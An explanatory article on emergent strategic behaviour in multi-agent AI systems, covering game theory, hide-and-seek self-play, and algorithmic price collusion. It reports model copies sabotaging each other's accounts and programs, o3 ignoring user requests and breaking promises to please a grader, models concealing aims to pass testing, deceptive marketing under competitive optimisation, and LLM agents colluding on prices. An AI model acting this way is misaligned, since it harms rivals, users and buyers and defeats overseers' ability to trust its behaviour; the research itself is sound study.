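# Emergent strategic behaviour in multi-agent systems: coordination, competition for resources and persistence toward objectives

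## Agents, objectives and the two readings of their behaviour

A multi-agent system is a group of agents in a shared environment, where what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes a small example. Anthropic had three copies of the same model translate one piece of server software into three different programming languages, and told none of them about the other two. The copies soon began locking each other's accounts and killing each other's programs, although their instructions mentioned neither rivals nor sabotage.

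There are two ways to read a result like this. The agents may have developed a kind of agency that nobody gave them, with their own goals and strategies. Or the sabotage may be the inevitable result of giving three persistent agents incompatible instructions and administrator rights on the same machine. The same question comes up for agents that learn to play games, set prices or share a resource. Answering it requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning and game theory.

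### One agent and its reward

In the minimal sense, an agent is a system that observes, acts, and has an objective that somebody trained or told it to meet, so even a thermostat qualifies. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in nearly the same way, as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals. Richer definitions of agency require more than this, and researchers disagree about how much more.

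In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of its environment (in a maze, only the corridor ahead). It chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The environment changes in response, and the learning algorithm receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

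Later rewards usually count for less. The quantity to maximise is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Discounting therefore builds in some hurry, and without it odd things can happen: in many games the best undiscounted policy is to put off every risky move for ever.

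### Several agents: games, best responses, equilibria

That last observation comes from Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). The paper starts from a defect in single-agent theory, which treats other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game drops that assumption. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a version with a fixed number of steps, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the framework to agents built on language models.

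The agents' reward functions can be identical, which makes the agents a team, or they can sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. Most interesting cases lie in between. In all of these cases, the result of an agent's action depends on the other agents' policies, which may also be changing.

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual illustration, two suspects, A and B, are held in separate cells, and each chooses between staying silent and accusing the other. Each table entry gives their years in prison as negative numbers, A's first.

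| | B stays silent | B accuses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| A accuses | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B stays silent, A gets −1 for silence and 0 for accusing, so accusing is better. If B accuses, A gets −5 for silence and −3 for accusing, so accusing is better again. B's position is the same, so the only equilibrium is for both to accuse. Each then serves three years, but would have served only one if both had stayed silent. They reach this outcome although neither wanted it and nobody designed it.

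When the two play repeatedly, the discount factor γ matters. Littman notes that γ can represent the probability that the game continues after the current move. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, staying silent at first and then copying A's previous move. If A always stays silent, A's discounted total is −1/(1−γ). If A always accuses, A gets 0 once and −3 in every later round, for a total of −3γ/(1−γ). Staying silent is better when γ exceeds 1/3, and in that range alternating between the two moves does no better. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, though both players always accusing remains an equilibrium too. The discount factor, which an engineer may have chosen to keep the sums finite, therefore helps determine whether cooperation can last.

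An equilibrium is a limited guide to what agents will do. When a game has several equilibria, the definition does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach. Murphy adds that an equilibrium may not specify what an agent should do once play has left the expected path, which is a problem when all the agents are still learning.

### How the agents are made

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Littman tried an early form of self-play on a toy version of soccer, played on a four-by-five grid. One agent used an ordinary algorithm, Q-learning, and trained against another of identical design. It then won 99.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and 76.3% against a hand-written player. But when Littman froze the agent's policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, the agent won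 no games. Q-learning settles on one fixed move in each situation, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. A second algorithm, which prepares for the worst opponent and mixes its moves at random, still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger.

Self-play fits a policy to the opponents it happens to produce, and this can be enough to reach very strong play. Zhang and colleagues recall that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed human play through games against itself and found strategies that human players had never used.

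Agents based on large language models are developed differently. Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict text written by people, so it learns a great deal about bargaining, feuds and truces before it receives any reward. They then train it further with rewards from a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. Finally, someone gives the model tools, memory and an instruction, and lets it act over many steps. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, argues that pretraining still substantially influences behaviour after the reward stage. One reason is that training cannot reinforce a trick the model never happened to try, even if the trick would have earned reward.

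This difference affects how far game theory applies. Agents trained through self-play have adapted to each other over a huge number of games. Language-model agents may first interact in deployment, in which case no process has pushed their policies towards being best responses to one another. Their behaviour towards each other then depends on how their earlier training generalises.

### Where the objective sits

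An agent's objective can mean the reward function, the instruction, or what the trained system actually pursues, and these may not match.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how easily the objective an agent pursues can differ from the intended one. Their agent played a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still navigating the level competently. They call the coin the intended objective and "go right" the behavioural objective. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where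 keys were scarce. Given twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned no reward. The agent behaved as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself rather than a means of opening chests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, where people wrote down a goal that poorly captured what they meant. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

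Language models can also disregard instructions in order to satisfy a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one transcript, the user asks for an odd number, stray data reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked that transcript by hand, so it proves little about how often this happens. Their experiment provides better evidence. They trained copies of a snapshot on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and others a grader that rewards honesty, then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first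 set of documents and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. On this task, the later model's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The method cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval in itself or as a means to something else.

This makes "their objectives conflicted" an ambiguous explanation. The three agents in the Anthropic case differed only in their instructions. They were copies of one model, so they shared a reward history and whatever goals it had produced.

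### When the optimising happens

Calling an agent's behaviour "optimised" is similarly ambiguous, because either the training process or the agent itself may do the optimising. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the learning algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well. The resulting network may just be a set of heuristics that score well, without doing any search itself. But training can also produce a network that searches through possible plans for those that best meet some objective, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. This search happens when the agent runs, after training has finished.

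Even within a run, optimising can mean either choosing among candidates or steering, a distinction the essay *Selection vs Control* makes. A heat-seeking missile steers, because it keeps correcting its course towards the heat without comparing destinations. A language-model agent might choose by writing out several plans and picking one, or steer by fixing each error as it appears, and both look like persistence from outside.

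Between training and the run, developers select among whole systems by testing candidate models, releasing some and sending others back. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that this selection can work against what training rewards. A model that cares only about reward does very well in training, but developers can catch it by credibly offering high reward for something harmful. The same testing may favour a model that conceals its aims in order to be released. Selection can also happen without changing any network, when many copies read and write a shared memory and some notes persist and spread better than others.

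An agent might disable a rival's account because similar actions were rewarded in training, because its developers kept the most persistent of several candidates, or because it worked out during the run that the rival was in its way. The log of a single run may look much the same in each case.

Agents optimise under constraints, including the physics of the environment, limits on time and computing power, permissions, communication channels and rivals. Zhang and colleagues would add social norms and institutional rules. Constraints shape strategies as much as rewards do. In Littman's soccer game, a player who tries to enter an occupied square loses the ball to whoever is standing there, so a good defence is to stand where the opponent wants to go. This strategy follows from the collision rule and the value of a goal, without any specific rule about blocking.

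### The two readings

On the first reading, behaviour like the three copies' sabotage shows emergent agency. The agents, or the group they form, have acquired goals or ways of pursuing goals that nobody specified, so predicting their behaviour requires asking what they are trying to achieve. On the second, the behaviour is the expected product of the training setup, meaning everything the designers fixed, including the environment, reward, training data, learning algorithm and other agents present. For language-model agents, the setup also includes the instruction and the permissions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers both ideas, listing "emergent agency" and "selection pressures" separately among its seven risk factors. On both readings, nobody explicitly specified the behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues' description of such behaviours as "not pre-programmed, but emerge through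 situated interaction" is compatible with either.

The setup reading is better supported when someone can predict behaviour from the setup. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for the training of a language model. It models the growth of reward as dR/dt = κησ, where σ is the spread of rewards within a group of the model's attempts and κη is a constant fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, the resulting predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains that followed. A second equation, using only measurements taken before the reward training began, predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. However, several agents learning at once keep changing one another's rewards, so a forecast for them would also have to track those changes.

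The agency reading gains weight where an agent meets circumstances that its training never covered and finds new means to the same end.

The two readings may be compatible. The agent that ran past the coin goes right because of the levels it was trained on, and a small change to those levels would have produced a different agent. But the easiest way to predict its path through an unfamiliar level is to assume that it is trying to reach the far end. The readings conflict only when someone also claims that the goal explains something the training levels cannot, or that describing a goal is useless to anyone who knows the levels.

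## How competition in training produces unplanned strategies

### Strategy and mere reaction

An agent behaves strategically when it chooses its actions based on what others will do, rather than only reacting to what they have already done. In hide-and-seek, a hider that backs away from any seeker in view is only reacting. It would be acting strategically if it locked a ramp in place before the seekers could move, to stop them climbing it.

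It is hard to tell whether an agent that secures ramps is anticipating its opponent's moves during the game. It may have learned the behaviour in training because earlier versions of the network lost when they left ramps unsecured. An experimenter can at least check whether the behaviour depends on the opponent by changing what the opponent is able to do.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two small drones to race each other in simulation. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it otherwise, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for turning hard. It earned nothing for speed, overtaking or blocking. Against an opponent that was still flying, the trained drone averaged 5.9 metres per second and passed the final gate at 8.3. Against an opponent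 that had crashed, it averaged 5.3 and passed the final gate at 5.4. The slower flight makes sense because no rival could take the bonuses for leading, so the drone mainly needed to avoid crashing. In one real flight, a drone with a narrow lead swung wide into a gate and forced its rival outwards into the frame.

The drones' flying depends on what the opponent can still do, and in that sense it is strategic, but this doesn't prove foresight. The policy turns the opponent's current position and velocity directly into flight commands, so slowing down beside a stationary drone could be a learned reflex.

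### How an autocurriculum works

Strategies like these can build on one another when both sides keep learning. Write J(h, s) for the total reward that hiders can expect when they follow policy h and the seekers follow policy s. If the rewards sum to zero, the seekers expect −J(h, s). In its simplest form, each round of training makes two small changes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h J(h,s), \qquad s \leftarrow s - \eta\,\nabla_s J(h,s)$$

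Here η is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction in which J rises fastest. The seekers try to make J(h, s) small, but its value depends on h as well as s. When the hiders' policy changes, the seekers therefore face a new problem, even though the environment and the reward have not changed.

If some hiders in a game of hide-and-seek happen to push two boxes together and stay out of sight for longer, training makes that behaviour more common. Once most hiders build forts, seekers gain little from chasing alone. Dragging a ramp up to a wall, which was previously useless, now sometimes brings a hider into view, so training makes that more common too. Hiders then benefit from getting rid of the ramps. The competing learners keep setting each other new tasks, in an order that no teacher chose. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) call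 this an autocurriculum, a term they take from Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives two limits to the process, the range of strategies the environment permits and the agents' capacity to learn. Progress isn't guaranteed even within those limits. In rock-paper-scissors, when one learner starts to favour rock, paper becomes the better choice, then scissors, then rock again, and neither player ends up stronger. Strategies accumulate only where a counter to the newest strategy also works against the older ones.

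### The hide-and-seek study

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, at each step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the arena gets −10. Agents get no reward for touching objects, so a box affects rewards only by changing who can see whom.

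The discount factor, γ, helps make preparation worthwhile. Work done on the first step cannot bring any reward until 96 steps later. The researchers set γ to 0.998, so a reward that far away keeps about 83% of its value (0.998⁹⁶ ≈ 0.83). With γ at 0.99, it would keep only 38%.

Over three training runs, the agents went through six stages. The episode counts below are approximate running totals. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which is based on interviews with the team.

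| Stage | Side | Episodes so far | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start | – |
| Building forts from locked boxes | hiders | 25 million | chasing |
| Climbing in with ramps | seekers | 100 million | forts |
| Locking ramps at the arena's edge | hiders | 110 million | ramps |
| "Surfing" on boxes | seekers | 380 million | locked ramps |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | 458 million | surfing |

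The hiders kept their earlier strategies as they learned new ones. In the final stage they locked the ramps and spare boxes and still built a fort, so the seekers gained nothing by returning to an older plan. However, a new strategy did not always increase reward. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

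Hiders in larger teams divided the work, often bringing separate boxes to the building site. In the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The number of locked boxes grew more slowly than team size, possibly in part because some games have few boxes to lock. Hiders have a reason to share the work because they are rewarded as a team, so each benefits when another locks a box.

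### Which stages could an analyst have predicted?

An analyst who knew the reward and the physics of the hide-and-seek game could predict its first four stages without watching a match. The reward alone leads to running and chasing. Hiders can be expected to build forts because boxes block sight, locked boxes stay in place, and seekers start frozen. Seekers can then be expected to use ramps to get over the walls, and hiders to respond by locking the ramps, since seekers cannot unlock what hiders have locked. According to Quanta Magazine, none of these four stages surprised the researchers, who thought ramp defence would be the last.

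Box surfing surprised OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that the agents found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". A seeker brings a box to the edge of the arena, climbs one of the locked ramps, steps onto the box, grabs it, and rides it to the fort. This works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body even when the agent is not standing on the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it.

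Yet every step of surfing follows from rules that the researchers had written or adopted. A locked ramp can still be climbed, the seekers cannot unlock it, and a box that the hiders have left unlocked is free to move. Surfing is therefore the best known response to hiders who lock only the ramps. An analyst who had listed the exact effect of each action could have worked it out, but nobody did, and the learning algorithm needed about 270 million more episodes after ramp defence to find it. The sixth stage, in which the hiders lock the boxes, also surprised the team, but only because the team had not foreseen surfing. Anyone who knew about surfing could have guessed that the hiders would respond this way.

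The agents found other exploits besides surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, recounts that the arena had no boundary in early versions, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of play. Dharna and colleagues class these as exploits of a flawed environment, which is fair, since the designers wanted strategies that a person might try. But that distinction depends only on the designers' intentions and plays no part in the training algorithm, for which using a ramp and exploiting a bug are both ways to change who sees whom.

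How far the agents get depends heavily on the training setup as well as the reward and the physics. The standard run, with batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded counts in the table. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted. Training also used a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agents themselves could see, training stalled at ramp use on the same computing budget.

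Variety in the training games mattered as much. Without walls, the number of stages fell from six to four. With no walls and only one agent on each side, there were only two stages, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. But one-on-one games with seven boxes of fixed shape still produced all six stages, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. This pattern would have been hard to predict.

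In one variant of the game, hiders could also earn points by eating food that appeared in a central square, as long as they stayed hidden. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole food area. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, presumably because a fort around the larger area was too hard to discover or to finish building.

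In another variant, the seekers scored only by collecting food and the hiders only by preventing it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders spent the preparation phase pushing the seekers into a corner and walling them in with boxes. The seekers could not move themselves during this phase, but no rule stopped the hiders from pushing them. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking the other two's way out.

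With enough care and a complete list of the rules, an analyst can therefore work out which strategies would be rewarded. Which of those strategies the agents learn in a given run, and when, depends on the learning algorithm, the scale and the mix of training games. These are all part of the training setup, so the failed predictions are not evidence against the view that the setup explains the strategies. They do show that predicting anything from the setup requires a lot of detail about it. Whether the strategies count as "emergent" depends on the sense of the word.

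### How far the skills carried

Finding new ways to reach the same goal would be better evidence of agency if the agents could do it outside the game they had trained on. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task, then compared them with networks trained from scratch and with agents previously rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states.

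The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes learned slightly more slowly than a network trained from scratch and reached the same final score. Agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages.

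The researchers think that the skills are tied to the game in which the agents learned them, but the agents coped with small changes to it, such as a fourth hider or a third ramp, without retraining. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work trains agents for "one particular niche" or aims at the kind of problem-solving that lets humans and higher animals deal with new situations. Judging by the shelter task, the agents were mostly trained for a niche. Their new strategies came much more from training over a vast number of games than from any agent's inventiveness during a single game.

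### Self-play since 2025

Agents that start with general knowledge can develop strategies within a few dozen games. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with a pretrained model, with one copy hiding and one seeking. The agents saw the arena only through generated video images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its mistakes and added notes to a written "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one case, a seeker fell short on a leap, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

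Chi and colleagues point out that these figures cannot be compared with Baker and colleagues' 25 million and 100 million episodes as a measure of learning speed. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover what a ramp does. A pretrained model already has that knowledge, and its training data may well have included accounts of the earlier experiment. The model still had to learn how to carry out the idea from a first-person view. The moved ramp is nevertheless a different kind of evidence from box surfing, because the correction came within a game or so of the failure rather than after millions of episodes of trial and error.

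The racing drones offer a cleaner test of what competition adds, because Pasumarti and colleagues also trained a drone on the same rewards without an opponent. That drone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs on the harder track with obstacles. The drone trained in competition handled obstacles and won 91% of its simulated races on average. But it had a weakness much like that of Littman's soccer players. In three real races against a poorly flying opponent of a kind it had not trained with, it crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead.

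Self-play is now also used to train language models to reason. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. A small model's average on eight reasoning and mathematics tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although no test material appeared in training. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Practice against a fixed opponent also did worse than self-play, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits, as the theory of the autocurriculum would suggest. Self-play training was fragile. Without a correction for the advantage one side of a game may have over the other, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 steps.

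In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 new games and automatic checks to reject those that did not match their own rules. Training on this larger collection raised a small model's score across 13 tests from 45.5% to 64.9%. Most of the gain came from imitating games that a bigger model had played against itself, which brought the score to 62.5%. The small model's own self-play added the remaining 2.4 points. Imitation on just the three *SPIRAL* games, with the same amount of data, reached 60.6%, so the variety of games also made a modest difference.

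Improvement from self-play among language models tends to stall. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that one method's gains levelled off after the third of six rounds, and *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training that collapses after early gains, partly because the problems it generates cycle between a few types. One remedy for cycling is to keep the old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, with each new program facing all its predecessors. The programs became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour, which suggests that the game's setup matters more than the accidents of a particular run.

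Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, traced one training plateau to an unplanned strategy. In their system, one copy of a model invents mathematical problems and another tries to prove them. The inventor earns reward for problems that are hard but solvable. Over a long run, it began producing convoluted statements that met this standard but taught the solver nothing useful. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The researchers added a third copy to score each problem for clarity and relevance. After 200 rounds with this change, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion that had four attempts at each. The researchers wrote the scoring rules by running a long trial and noting what was wrong with the problems it produced, rather than by deducing the rules from the reward.

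Competing for people's approval can have the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a small base. The models changed in this way even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Unlike box surfing, the direction of this change was easy to foresee, because the training selected for winning over the audience and truthfulness appeared only in the instructions.

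## Coordination, collusion and identical behaviour

Agents that are supposed to compete sometimes act together, and it can be hard for an observer to tell why. For example, several sellers might all charge the same high price because they share the profits, because they agreed on the price in messages, because each expects that a cut would start a price war, or because they are copies of one model that chose the same price from the same information.

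### Four explanations and their tests

When agents cooperate for a shared reward, each helps because it gains when the group gains, like the hiders in hide-and-seek. Agents collude when they are supposed to compete or act independently but instead coordinate at the expense of others, such as buyers. This is agreed collusion if they arrange it through messages, and tacit collusion if they respond only to one another's actions. In correlated action, agents behave alike because they run on the same model and see much the same information, and they may not know that the others exist.

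| Explanation | What keeps the agents in step | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation for a shared reward | Each gains when the group gains | Reward each agent only for its own results |
| Agreed collusion | Messages | Remove the channel |
| Tacit collusion | Retaliation against anyone who breaks ranks | Force one agent to deviate and see whether the others punish it |
| Correlated action | Same model, same information | Mix the models |

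The explanations can overlap, since copies of one model can also make agreements. If prices stay high after an experimenter removes the communication channel, the agents did not need messages to keep them high, but messages may still have helped while they were available.

### When a high price can last

Tacit collusion depends on how much the sellers value future profits. Suppose n sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 per unit. In each round, 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, provided the price is at most 20. Sellers with equal prices split the buyers equally. If there is only one round, no shared price above 10 is stable, because a seller who charges slightly less gets all the buyers. Competition therefore drives the price down to 10, where no seller makes a profit.

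If everyone charges 20, the sellers together earn 10 × 100 = 1,000 per round, or 1,000/n each. Now suppose the game repeats, and all sellers charge 20 until someone undercuts, after which they all charge 10 for ever. With discount factor γ, a seller who holds the price expects

$$\frac{1000}{n}\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1000}{n(1-\gamma)}$$

A seller who undercuts gets just under 1,000 once and then nothing. Holding the price is at least as good when

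$$\frac{1000}{n(1-\gamma)} \ge 1000, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Extra sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to protect, while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

Milder punishments require more patience. If the price war lasts only two rounds before everyone returns to 20, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.62. A one-round war is never enough to deter undercutting. The sellers also must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would undercut in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

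The threshold does not depend on the price of 20. Sellers who are patient enough can sustain any price between 10 and 20, so they still have to settle on one, and messages make that easier. Tacit collusion also requires sellers to remember past prices and care about future profits. If prices stay high after an experimenter removes either the memory or the concern for future profits, the sellers were not colluding in this sense.

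### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms would discover such strategies by themselves. Their sellers used Q-learning, the algorithm from Littman's soccer game. Each seller keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted profit it can expect if it charges price a in situation s. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the seller updates one of them:

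$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new situation and α sets the speed of learning. The sellers begin by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate. Nobody tells them to collude, and they cannot exchange messages.

In the main experiments, two sellers offered similar but not identical products, with γ at 0.95. Each session ran until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With middling settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

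$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit in the one-round equilibrium and πᴹ the profit if a single monopolist set both prices. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average gain lay between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

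To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let it return to its learned strategy. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had settled at 1.78 (against a cost of 1), the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The brief price war cost the deviating seller 3–4% of its discounted profits, and deviating was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round, which would be unlikely if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

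Collusion also mostly disappeared where theory predicts it should. In this market, a permanent price war can deter undercutting only if γ is at least about 0.4. With γ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could come from rounding to the nearest available price. Sellers with no memory of past prices made similarly modest gains.

### Strategy or poor exploration?

Prices can also stay high because the sellers never learned that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raise this objection using simulations of algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but imperfect exploration could explain those decisions without any sophisticated strategy.

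Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found clear cases of such mistakes. Their sellers kept prices high even when they had no memory or counted only the current round's profit. These sellers started with estimates that were far too high for every price. A seller tries the price with the highest estimate, earns less than estimated, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. The seller therefore tries some alternatives, but it can stop before learning that undercutting is more profitable. Banchio and Mantegazza studied a similar failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma and trace it to updating one estimate at a time. The estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating, so learners can keep switching between the two moves instead of settling on defection.

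*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) replied by comparing the two ways of exploring in a market much like the worked example, with a cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2. Without memory, sellers with inflated starting estimates ended up pricing well above cost, while sellers that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a one-round memory, the random explorers priced competitively at low discount factors and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits at high ones. The sellers with inflated estimates charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to 0. Patient random explorers punished forced price cuts, but the sellers whose high prices were mistakes did not.

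This is a good defence of the 2020 sellers, though it means accepting that high prices alone prove little. Epivent and Lambin found that those sellers also punish a rival for raising its price. Some textbook strategies do the same, but Calvano and colleagues admit that this behaviour is puzzling in sellers that learn only by trial and error.

If algorithms set high prices by mistake, better algorithms may bring those prices down. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

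*Artificial Collusion*, a later critique, argues that Q-learning poses little practical risk. The sellers learn collusive equilibria too slowly to be relevant to a firm. Competing firms would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed it. That much synchronisation would itself suggest an explicit cartel agreement. These objections make a cartel of Q-learning sellers unlikely in practice, but they don't refute the finding that sellers rewarded only for profit learned to retaliate.

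### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market. They gave each agent its cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and let it leave notes for its next decision. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a machine.

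The researchers ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each of two prompts, which differed by only a few lines. One prompt repeated that profit was the primary goal. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt that stressed profit led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A firm could therefore raise its prices by including a harmless-looking sentence in the prompt.

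Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as prices that rise above the competitive level without any human designing them to, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same definition. Under it, sellers whose prices were high only because they failed to learn would also count as colluding. Economists usually also require a scheme of rewards and punishments, so it matters why the agents set the prices they do.

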